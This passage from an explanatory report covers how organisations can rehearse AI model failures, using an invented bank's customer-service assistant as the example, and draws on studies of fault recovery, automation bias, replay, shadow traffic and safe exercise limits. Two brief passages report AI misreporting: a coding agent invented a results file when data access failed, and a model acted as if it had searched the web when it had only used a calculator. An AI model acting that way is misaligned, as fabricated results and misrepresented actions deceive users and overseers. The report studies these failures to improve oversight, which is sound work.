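*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports better results from 1,280 runs on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and using tools, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent criticises its own work, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). If the two designs were equally good and the faults independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight.

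The study has one author and used 20 tasks and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer ones have long since overtaken. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the comparison of fault types is very small. Each type had 80 runs, of which 75 succeeded with rate limits and 79 with time-outs. Gupta also counts only explicit errors as faults encountered in this comparison, which leaves out partial data, the fault that most often misled the agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study.

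These studies' measures of success can also miss wrong information. Gupta checked whether the right meeting or order was in the records at the end. Kraishan used a similar measure and found that altered values barely affected it. After such a fault, 60.4% of runs ended with the same records as a separate fault-free run, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. An agent that reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the customer doesn't change any record, so the invented bank could have sent hundreds of wrong letters even if its account records were all correct.

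An agent that notices a fault may still do the wrong thing. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks in which a data service refused access. Without help, the agent invented a results file in two of the six tasks with a smaller model and in three with a larger one. When the software running the model added a note that the agent could not fix the failure and should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs.

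Retrying an interrupted request can carry out the same action twice. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted actions with crashes and then replayed the requests. Simpler set-ups repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. A set-up with a full range of safeguards never did, but it ran at about a seventh of the simplest one's speed. The paper is a single-author preprint based on a test system, so the rates won't carry over to a bank. Still, an exercise on an agent that issues refunds should count the refunds as well as the error messages.

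### Can software identify the fault?

Engineers who notice a problem still have to identify the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* tests whether language models can do this from a system's records. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench (not to be confused with the AgentChaos package), contains 250 records of runs with one of ten faults each and 25 records of runs without faults. The best of five models ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. Runs whose fault had a definite location were also scored separately, and in 22% of these the model identified both the fault and the faulty component.

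Even with three guesses per run, the same model could identify only the obvious faults. At least one guess was right in 24 of 25 runs when a tool had failed outright, but in only four of 25 when a tool's output had been corrupted. When a guardrail, a check that should block forbidden requests, had let one through, the model identified the fault in only one of 25 runs. The models usually reported no fault in those runs. A record of a normal run on the same input helped them recognise oversized responses, but made them slightly worse at recognising corrupted output.

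These were general-purpose models with no special preparation, and the researchers did not test simple rules. A rule that flags any tool call lasting 15 seconds longer than usual might detect delays better than the models did. A similar rule for false sentences would need a written record of the correct facts to check them against.

Monitoring the general quality of the answers may not help either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested models in 100-turn conversations without injecting any fault. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns when the full conversation stayed in context. Logical coherence and agreement between repeated answers fell much less, and the similarity of the wording rose. No measure gave a reliable early warning across the three models, although the measures that need repeated answers were complete for only one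 of them. This kind of monitoring would probably miss the wrong card-dispute deadline, because the bank's model would give it fluently every time.

### Planting wrong advice in front of professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice, much as the control team would at the invented bank.

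*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest figures on the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each image looked on a standard scale. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

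| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice, so some of the difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled.

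A later experiment addresses that gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this probably refers to the odds, since a tenfold rise in probability is possible only if participants were otherwise right no more than 10% of the time. It adds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that AI explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in it.

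Trials with language models had similar results. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias while using a language model, even when it was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of overreliance, in a randomised trial of a voice assistant. It notes that most earlier randomised studies used written cases instead of a consultation that unfolds as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

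The bank's reviewers might do better or worse than these clinicians. They read 500 drafts a day, which encourages skimming. But they see the same questions repeatedly and may know a card-dispute deadline by heart, whereas rating a mammogram takes judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The bank should therefore inject mistakes that take different amounts of work to check. A reviewer can look up a deadline in seconds, but may have to open the customer's account to check a fee.

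### From catching a mistake to reporting a failure

Experiments on automation bias usually measure whether each person accepts wrong advice. The bank also needs to know whether anyone reports it.

Suppose reviewers catch half of all serious mistakes and report one in ten of those they catch (both figures are invented). Each serious mistake then has a 5% chance of being reported. The fault model based on the 2025 routing bug at Anthropic puts 40 serious mistakes into the queue in its first four hours. The chance that at least one is reported is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Forty people can therefore be quite likely, as a group, to report a small fault even if each of them is fairly inattentive.

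However, the bank's normal model would make about 200 serious mistakes in the same four hours, and these would produce about ten reports. The fault would add two more reports on average. Whoever reads the reports would have no reason to suspect anything unusual unless several included the same wrong deadline. The organisers should therefore record when somebody first connects the reports, as well as when the first one arrives.

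### Threat image projection

Airport security plants errors in real work without stopping it. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a picture of a fictional weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual whether the bag needs a search, and the software then reveals that the threat was artificial, whether or not the screener spotted it. The screener can then look at the bag again without the added picture, in case it contains a real threat.

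The method tests people at their usual machines, with real luggage and a real queue. It also gives them practice recognising items they may never see in a real bag. As with other injected faults, the organisers know the right answer, whereas a real weapon that gets through usually leaves no record.

That missing record also makes the method hard to validate, because nobody can compare a screener's score with the share of real threats that he or she misses. Several things could make the score misleading:

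- An inserted picture may look artificial, for instance if its brightness doesn't match the rest of the bag.
- Screeners may learn to recognise pictures that they have seen before.
- The collection may not include the threats that real attackers would use.
- A screener who flags nearly every bag will find nearly every fictional threat, so the score means little without the number of false alarms.

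Threat image projection tests only the screener's decision at the screen. Testers who carry concealed replica weapons through the checkpoint provide a separate check, and they also test the search that should follow.

The invented bank could copy the method by giving each reviewer one false draft a day. The application would reveal the mistake as soon as the reviewer approved or corrected the draft, and would replace it with the correct draft before anything went to the customer. A reviewer already sees about ten serious mistakes in 500 drafts, so one more would raise the error rate only from 2% to 2.2%.

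In 20 working days the bank would collect 800 results. If reviewers caught half of the false drafts and the results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points for the whole group and about 22 points for one reviewer, who would have only 20 results. The bank could learn whether its reviewers as a group were becoming less careful, but a month's results would be a poor basis for ranking individual reviewers.

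If the application revealed each mistake immediately, the bank also couldn't test whether staff notice a pattern, and staff would have no need to report a false draft. To test reporting and the decision to switch models, the organisers have to keep the mistakes secret until the exercise ends.

### The prevalence problem

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Vision researchers call this the prevalence effect, and it is a concern in baggage screening and reading medical scans. It also creates a problem for exercises, because organisers who inject many errors to get quick results make staff more alert than they normally are.

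A simple model shows how this can happen even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose every draft gives a reviewer some feeling of doubt, and she checks the draft properly if her doubt exceeds a threshold. Her doubt follows a bell curve. On average, it is two standard deviations higher for wrong drafts than for right ones. Suppose also that missing a mistake costs the bank ten times as much as checking a good draft unnecessarily. If p is the share of drafts that are wrong, the threshold with the lowest total cost, in standard deviations above her average doubt about a right draft, is:

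**threshold = 1 + ½ × ln[(1 − p) / 10p]**

When mistakes are rare, most doubts are false alarms, so it makes sense to ignore the weaker ones. She should act on weaker doubts too when mistakes are common. The table gives the results for three error rates.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Threshold | Wrong drafts she checks | Right drafts she checks unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.79 | 58% | 4% |
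| 6% | 1.22 | 78% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 85% | 17% |

If an exercise added wrong drafts equal to 4% of all messages, the bank's error rate would rise from 2% to about 6%. The organisers might then report that reviewers catch 78% of mistakes, when the same people would catch 58% on an ordinary day. Real reviewers don't calculate an ideal threshold, and they need time to notice that errors have become more common, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

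This reviewer also checks more good drafts unnecessarily, with the number rising from about 18 a day to about 52. If the bank's reviewers start questioning far more correct drafts during an exercise, they have probably become more suspicious, and the organisers shouldn't treat the catch rate as normal. Knowing that an exercise is under way could also make reviewers more suspicious.

The experiments on automation bias have this problem too. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. The high error rate might have put the radiologists on their guard, in which case they would do even worse in practice. But the first ten suggestions, all correct, had encouraged them to trust the system, and they may never have realised how often it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the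 study's figures directly to practice.

A high error rate is sometimes realistic, however. Some real failures spoil a large share of answers at once, and staff who become suspicious when an exercise simulates one are responding as they would in real life. If the bank wants to know how soon its staff would notice a failure that affects 16% of conversations, the exercise should affect 16% of conversations. But the bank should not use the resulting catch rate to estimate how many ordinary errors reviewers find.

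For that estimate, the organisers could count only the first injected mistake each reviewer sees, before the exercise has had much chance to change anyone's behaviour. This would give the invented bank 40 results and a 95% range of about 15 points either way. Repeating the exercise would narrow the range, but only if the bank first waited for the reviewers to return to their usual habits, which it could judge from their rate of unnecessary checks.

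## What can be tested without exposing customers?

An organisation can test most of its software, and some of what its staff do, on copies of real work whose results never reach a customer. The table lists four settings for such tests, roughly ordered by distance from production, with the furthest first. The digital twin is hard to place in this order because it runs on live data but its results are only predictions.

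| Setting | How it works at the invented bank | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded messages go through the faulty path | Which wrong drafts get past the bank's checks | Delays, queues and what the customer would have said next |
| Staging replica | A separate copy of the gateway, application and queue handles recorded or invented messages | Whether the gateway switches to a fallback that works | Faults that need real load or real account systems |
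| Shadow traffic | Copies of today's messages go through the faulty path, and nobody uses the drafts | How software copes with current messages and timing | How reviewers and customers react |
| Digital twin | A simulation updates itself from live counts of messages and staff | How quickly a backlog would grow | Any failure that its builders left out |

### Replay of recorded cases

The largest test of replay, from OpenAI, covered about 1.3 million conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. The researchers used these counts to predict the model's behaviour in production, then checked the predictions after each release.

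Across 60 replay predictions for three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are probably far more common than others, and a forecast can have a high correlation just by ranking them correctly. For the latest release, GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate on average. Replay was more useful where rates changed substantially. It was more accurate than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

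The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and production. Without those differences, no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The invented bank should therefore first replay some messages without a fault and check that about 2% of the drafts contain serious mistakes, the usual rate.

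Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because in a new run it may make a tool call that isn't in the recording. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" mode that returns the recorded tool outputs and a "live" mode that queries the real systems, which have changed since the recording. *MIRAGE* (2026) lists other substitutes, from returning the closest recorded answer to building a mock server that keeps track of state. If an agent issues a simulated refund and then looks up the balance, the mock server can subtract the refund, whereas a recorded balance won't include it.

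Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses in recorded coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A second model, acting as judge, saw a real session and a simulated one and tried to tell which was real. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help. The error rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool calls and read-only network services, so this judge did little better than guessing. But the simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots.

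### A staging replica

A staging replica is a separate copy of the production software that engineers can break without affecting customers. A cyber range is a similar copy of a network, used to practise attack and defence. At the invented bank, engineers could block the first model in the replica and find out in minutes whether the second model accepts the bank's requests.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests the AI agents that help its Brazilian customers with their cards. A simulator called Snowglobe plays the customers and also answers the agent's tool calls, so no real card is affected when the agent reissues one. To compare simulated results with production results, Nubank scored 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four versions of an agent that it had already deployed.

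The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.74, and the simulation put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order. This is weak evidence because there were only four versions, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. Snowglobe still did better than a simpler simulator that the researchers built by prompting a language model. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last. Snowglobe's simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones.

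Nubank then ran live trials of two changes that had passed the simulation. A new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points compared with the old agent, and a later change of model raised it by 8.8 points. These results suggest that the simulation helps Nubank choose between versions, though they can't show how many good candidates it rejected. Two of the authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

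For a failure exercise, the replica's main weakness is that, as Alcobaça and colleagues say, their method does not test delays, side effects, lasting changes to records or the systems behind the tools. It would not reveal, for example, that a slow account system makes an agent issue the same refund twice. Nubank's correlation also may not hold for injected faults, because it came from comparing ordinary versions of an agent.

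### Shadow traffic, step by step

Shadow traffic means copies of real requests sent to a second system whose outputs nobody uses. The invented bank might use it to test whether its policy filter blocks wrong card-dispute deadlines in replies to current customer messages.

1. **Copy the request.** The gateway forwards every message to the normal model and copies 5% of them to a second path. It never waits for the second path, so a crash there can't delay a customer's reply.
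2. **Send the copy down the faulty path.** A proxy puts the wrong deadline into the draft, which then goes through a copy of the filter.
3. **Replace tools that act on the world with stubs.** A stub is a small program that returns a believable answer and does nothing else. If the model asks to block a card, the stub replies that the card is blocked and logs the request. Tools that only look things up can stay connected.
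4. **Compare.** The bank compares the two paths' subject labels, filter decisions, response times and tool requests.
5. **Discard.** The bank deletes the shadow draft and keeps only the scores.

Mirroring 5% of the bank's 20,000 daily messages adds 1,000 model calls a day, if each message needs one call. The bank may also want a second shadow path with a null fault for comparison, which would add another 1,000. If the proxy only edits finished drafts, it can edit a copy of the live draft and avoid nearly all of these calls. Any extra calls should have their own usage allowance with the provider. Otherwise the shadow traffic could push real messages over the rate limit and harm customers.

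If 3% of messages concern disputed payments, the bank will collect about 30 relevant drafts a day. After five days it would have about 150, enough to estimate the share that the filter blocks, to within about eight percentage points.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence that live traffic reveals faults a replica misses. It reports experiments with upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body. Shadow mode revealed an average of eight cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from policy per run that sandbox tests had missed. The sandbox tests revealed no unstable retrying because that fault appeared only under live timing. This was a research experiment, so the numbers are weak evidence of what a bank would find.

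### Why a shadow conversation stops after one reply

A customer tells the invented bank that she doesn't recognise a payment. The live reply is "Do you still have your card?" The shadow reply, which she never sees, is "Do you want to dispute the payment?" She answers "Yes," meaning that she still has her card, but the shadow system would treat this as a request to dispute the payment. The shadow conversation can't continue, because her message answers the live reply.

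Replay has the same problem. A recorded "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense when the agent asks a different question (Luo and Gao, 2026, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*).

The bank can avoid this by giving the shadow system the real conversation so far at each message, including the live replies, and asking for one new draft. Williams and colleagues also generated a single reply per conversation, and found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with more. But they were predicting how often a model misbehaves, while Luo and Gao are more concerned with failures that take several turns to appear, such as an agent asking again for information that the customer has already given. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also notes that scoring single replies to a fixed history doesn't show how well a whole conversation goes. This method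 also leaves out customers' reactions to errors, such as querying a wrong deadline, and user complaints helped to uncover several of the real incidents at AI providers.

A simulated customer can respond to the shadow reply, but probably won't complain as a real one would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative: they gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. An exercise with simulated customers could therefore make a fault look harder to notice, and less harmful, than it is.

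No simple correction will fix the errors that simulated customers introduce. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers made a simulator favour one agent, the agents' scores and ranks changed, but three sets of tests for simulator quality failed to detect the bias. The bank could at least have a few employees play customers in a sample of the conversations and compare the results with those from the simulator.

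### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation kept in step with the real system by live data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how engineers can use one to try out a new controller for a communications network. The new controller proposes actions, the existing controller ignores them, and the twin estimates what they would have done. The engineers can then calculate:

**extra risk = predicted cost of the proposed action − predicted cost of the action taken**

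A positive score means the new controller looks riskier. The engineers should keep testing until the score is stable across different traffic levels and broken links.

A twin of the invented bank's queue would track how many messages are arriving and how many reviewers are working. Suppose the model stops at 10:00 and reviewers write replies by hand at five minutes each. Forty reviewers answer 480 messages an hour while 2,500 arrive, so after two hours the backlog is 4,040. The twin would also show that the backlog doesn't shrink when the model returns at noon, which managers might overlook. Even with the model, the 40 reviewers can only just keep up with new messages, so all of them would have to work more than an hour and a half of overtime to clear the backlog.

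Anyone could do this sum on paper with average figures, but the twin uses today's figures, which matter if nine reviewers are ill. Its result still depends on the five-minute guess, and it can't show that the second model rejects the bank's requests unless somebody has already thought of that possibility. The bank could check the twin by running it on data from past busy days and comparing the backlog it predicts with the real one.

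### Testing reviewers on closed cases

These settings involve the 40 reviewers only if the bank gives them something to review. The safest way to do this is a separate session with messages that the bank has already answered. The organisers put wrong deadlines or fees into a few of the draft replies, and the session's software is not connected to the system that sends replies.

Closed cases are better than invented ones because people can often tell which cases are invented. At Nubank, seven experts who tried to sort real conversations from simulated ones correctly identified 35 of the 50 simulated ones. But the answer recorded in a closed case isn't always reliable, since the original reviewer may have missed a mistake. Luo and Gao found that even the human judgments they used as a reference needed revision. Somebody therefore has to check every case before the session.

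Each reviewer can read about 60 drafts in an hour. If all 40 reviewers read the same 60, the organisers need only three hours to check them, at three minutes a draft. But the result then depends heavily on how hard the three planted mistakes are to spot, and reviewers who finish early may tell their colleagues about them. Giving each reviewer the same 57 correct drafts and three from a pool of 30 wrong ones would largely solve both problems and add about an hour and a half of checking.

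The session measures whether reviewers can find mistakes when they are looking for them. They know it is a test and no customer is waiting, so the catch rate is likely to be higher than on an ordinary day. Old dates can reveal that a case isn't current, and the customer's account may have changed since, but the organisers can move the dates forward and supply a saved copy of the account page. They can't easily recreate a slow afternoon on which three reviewers each correct the same wrong deadline and none of them mentions it, so the session doesn't test reporting or the decision to switch models.

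### Copies of customers' data

Replay, replicas and shadow traffic can protect customers from wrong replies while exposing their private information. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered an example in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but left the database in place for nearly 18 months. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" told the company that he had gained access to data on about 322,000 people. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000). According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the regulator found that the failure to delete the database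 had directly allowed the breach.

The court held that a company may copy customers' data for testing if the test is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. It saw a specific link between correcting errors in a subscriber database and providing the service subscribers had contracted for. But the company may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections require, even if it simply forgot to delete it. A bank that rehearses a failure isn't correcting a known error, so the link is less direct, and its lawyers would have to argue that the rehearsal is compatible with the original purpose.

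Financial firms in the EU face a stricter rule under technical standards published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Their test environments may store production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form. In pseudonymised data, codes replace names, and anyone with the key can reverse the codes. A firm may make a temporary exception for a specific test if the responsible function approves it and the technology risk managers are told.

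Customers put personal details in the middle of sentences, where they are harder to remove than names in a database column. A message about a hotel bill from a brother's wedding could identify its writer even if it contained no names. Cleaning the data can also make a test less representative. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information automatically and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also left out business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attachments, so their estimates are most reliable for the remaining traffic.

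Public data avoid the problem but make predictions less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The invented bank would probably lose more accuracy, because few public conversations are about its card-dispute deadline. It could instead run the shadow path inside its production environment, under the same access controls as the live messages, and have the software delete each copy the day it is made.

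## How is harm limited when customers are exposed?

Engineers disagree about whether to inject faults into systems that customers are using. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering in software teams, cites practitioners on both sides. Haber argues that the method is most useful in production because test environments behave so differently. Green suggests using test or shadow environments to protect users. The review concludes that production is generally preferable if the team can control the fault. Gaikwad opposes injecting faults in model behaviour into production even under that condition, and would also forbid any injection tool that can be reached from a production system's controls.

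The two sides have different faults in mind. Netflix's experiments inject only errors and delays. A customer whose film won't start notices and can try again, and the software may have a fallback. Whether that fallback works often depends on real load, which is hard to simulate. Gaikwad's faults change what an answer says. A customer may not recognise the fault and may act on the answer, which can't be unsent. There is also less reason to expose customers to these faults, because monitoring software can examine the same text whether or not a customer receives it.

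Neither argument fully applies to the invented bank's reviewers. In a test session on closed cases, they know they are looking for mistakes, but in the real queue, any mistake they miss could reach a customer.

### How Netflix stops an experiment

Netflix ran the bookmarks experiment, which compared two groups of customers, on its Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP). Basiri and colleagues describe the rules that limit the harm its experiments can cause. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are likely to be at work. Concurrent experiments together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region. No experiment may run while engineers are moving customers out of a region that is having problems.

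A companion program, Monocle, chooses experiments automatically and rejects those it classifies as unsafe. It won't make a service fail if the software has no fallback for that service, or if engineers have recorded that the failure would affect something important, such as logging in. It also won't repeat a failed experiment until somebody has looked at the result.

ChAP also stops an experiment early if it appears to be hurting customers too much. Netflix's usual monitoring data are about five minutes old, so ChAP starts a separate job that counts successful and failed attempts to play a video in both groups and reports every second. Suppose, for illustration, that each group normally starts ten streams a second and a fault blocks every start in one group. Customers would lose about 3,000 starts in five minutes, but only about 50 if ChAP stopped the experiment after five seconds.

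Stopping quickly means acting on less evidence. ChAP's test for an early stop is cruder than its final analysis, and error counts are so noisy that Basiri and colleagues had to raise the error threshold substantially to avoid needless stops. A higher threshold means a real problem will affect more people before the experiment ends.

The invented bank can copy the limits but not the signal that triggers the stop, because its test group will produce only dozens of messages, too few for a quick statistical comparison. The bank also can't rely on an alarm that detects wrong card-dispute deadlines to end the exercise, since that alarm may be what it is testing. The control team should instead decide when to stop using the proxy's private log, which records which drafts are wrong.

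### Hospital "no-go" rules

Hospitals sometimes rehearse emergencies on working wards. *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation*, a review of published work, describes how simulated medicines or soiled equipment could harm a patient and how an exercise could tie up staff or emergency response systems needed elsewhere. Bajaj and colleagues (2018), whose paper the review covers, recommend that staff agree on "no-go" rules, which set out when a simulation must not go ahead. These differ from abort criteria, which end an exercise that has already started.

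Such rules are useful only if organisers are willing to cancel, and hospitals cancel often. *Inhospital cardiac arrest* reports that between July 2018 and December 2020 researchers cancelled 30 ward simulations and ran 36, six of which were interrupted. Acutely ill patients accounted for 12 of the cancellations, the pandemic for eight and a lack of capacity for seven. *National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor* gives a cancellation rate of 37.5% for one emergency department's programme, and *Design of simulation-based medical education* cites rates of 28 to 67% for unannounced simulations. The invented bank should probably schedule five live exercises a year if it wants to complete three.

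Hospitals also try to avoid disrupting care. Most of the Canadian emergency departments in *Uncovering success stories* brought in participants as additional staff, and three respondents used a formal safety checklist before each session. Teams chose times when the department was usually less busy, which is sensible but doesn't show how staff would cope when the department is busy. A maternity unit described in *A Safety Evaluation of the Impact of Maternity-Orientated Human Factors Training* instead held simulations during day, night and weekend shifts, and limited each to 15 or 20 minutes, including setup and the discussion afterwards.

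The invented bank might cancel the exercise if more than four reviewers are absent, if yesterday's messages are still waiting, or if its model provider has reported a real incident. A wrong draft left in the gateway's stored answers or in a customer's record would be like a simulated medicine left in a drug cupboard, so somebody has to search for these drafts when the exercise ends.

### Setting limits at the invented bank

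The bank could choose 1% of conversations and keep that group fixed throughout the exercise. Before choosing, it should exclude customers it knows to be vulnerable, such as the recently bereaved, and all messages about fraud, stolen cards or formal complaints. If it excluded them only from the group with the fault, the comparison group would contain a larger share of difficult messages. The bank won't know about every vulnerable customer, and an ordinary conversation can become urgent, so the proxy also needs a way to drop a conversation from the exercise and restore the original draft.

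No altered output should trigger an action that the bank can't undo. If the assistant can block a card or issue a refund, the organisers should disconnect those tools for the test group and have a person handle the requests.

Even a small test group can delay replies to other customers. Suppose the bank blocks the model's answers for 1% of messages, or 25 an hour, and reviewers write those replies by hand at five minutes each. That adds about 100 minutes of work an hour compared with reviewing the model's drafts. The reviewers were already fully occupied, so roughly 105 other replies an hour will be late. The exercise then affects about five times as many messages as the test group contains. Netflix limits this spillover by giving each group its own servers. Many hospitals bring in extra staff, and the bank could do the same with two extra people.

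The proxy should enforce the time limit itself. A good safeguard is to inject faults only while the proxy receives a signal from the control team every few seconds, so that the exercise ends if the team's computer crashes. Organisers often have to write the other abort criteria themselves, although some cloud services offer managed stop conditions. The table shows a possible set of these criteria, with invented thresholds.

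| Event | When to stop | Who or what stops the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The control team's signal disappears | After ten seconds | The proxy |
| The planned time or number of altered drafts runs out | Immediately | The proxy |
| Altered drafts reach customers | At the first one if the bank holds drafts before sending, otherwise at the fifth | Software that compares sent replies with the log |
| Customers wait too long | When the oldest message has waited 30 minutes longer than usual | Queue monitoring |
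| The real model or gateway fails | Immediately | The control team |

The control team also needs a manual stop outside the system under test, because a frozen gateway will block any stop command sent through it. A separate control that sends traffic directly to the model would avoid this problem. The team should test this control during the null-fault run before the exercise.

Stopping the fault doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. The bank's staff can use the proxy's log to identify customers who received a wrong reply, contact them the same day and, where the rules allow, honour the deadline they were given. But a customer may act before the correction arrives, or never read it.

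### How many customers does a measurement cost?

Suppose the invented bank has these limits but sends whatever its reviewers approve. It puts a serious mistake in the draft for 1% of messages, which at 2,500 messages an hour means about 17 altered drafts in 40 minutes. If reviewers catch 80% of them, about three reach customers. The bank could phone three people that afternoon, but it would have learned very little about how often its reviewers miss mistakes. With 17 drafts, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the reviewers could be missing anywhere from almost none of the mistakes to nearly 40% of them.

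The table shows what happens if the exercise runs for longer.

| Time at 1% of messages | Altered drafts | Wrong replies that reach customers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 17 | 3 | ±19 points |
| 2 hours | 50 | 10 | ±11 points |
| 2½ hours | 62 | 12 | ±10 points |
| About 10 hours | 246 | 49 | ±5 points |

If c is the catch rate and m is the margin of error, the number of altered drafts and the number that escape are approximately:

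**drafts needed = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²**

**escapes = drafts needed × (1 − c)**

Neither formula includes the size of the test group. If the bank reduces the group from 1% of messages to 0.1%, fewer customers receive a wrong reply each hour, but the exercise has to last ten times as long, so 12 people are still misled by the time the bank has its answer. A smaller group does give the bank more time to stop if something unexpected happens.

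More altered drafts reach customers if the reviewers are worse than expected. If they catch only half of the mistakes, a margin of error of ten points requires 96 altered drafts, and 48 of those reach customers. The bank can't know this beforehand because the exercise is meant to measure the catch rate. Stopping when the fifth altered draft reaches a customer would limit the harm but could make the estimate less precise. If reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, the exercise would end after about 25 altered drafts on average, with a margin of roughly 16 points.

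### Holding drafts before they are sent

The bank can avoid this trade-off by letting reviewers make their decisions and intercepting the altered drafts afterwards. Airport threat image projection likewise steps in after the screener's decision. At the bank, the hold would work like this:

1. Before altering a draft, the proxy adds the conversation to a hold list and waits for confirmation. If none arrives, it leaves the draft alone.
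2. The reviewer approves or corrects the draft as usual, and the screen shows that the reply has gone.
3. The program that sends replies finds the conversation on the list and keeps the reply back.
4. A member of the control team compares the reply with the log. If the reviewer missed the mistake, the control team records a miss and sends a correct reply. Otherwise, it checks the reviewer's correction and releases it.

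In the first step, the proxy updates the list before altering the draft, because in the reverse order a crash between the two actions could release a wrong draft that nobody was watching for.

If the hold works, none of the 12 missed mistakes reaches a customer, but a precise measurement takes staff time. Checking 62 replies at three minutes each takes about three hours, so two people could keep up during the two-and-a-half-hour exercise. Customers in the test group would wait a few minutes longer. The bank could even check the 246 drafts needed for a five-point margin, which would take about 12 hours.

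The bank should first test the hold by sending altered replies to addresses it owns. Even if the hold stops all 100 test replies, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean a 31% chance that at least one of the 12 missed mistakes gets through. A second, independent check would help. The organisers know which mistake they inserted, so a simple rule could block any reply to the test group that gives the wrong deadline.

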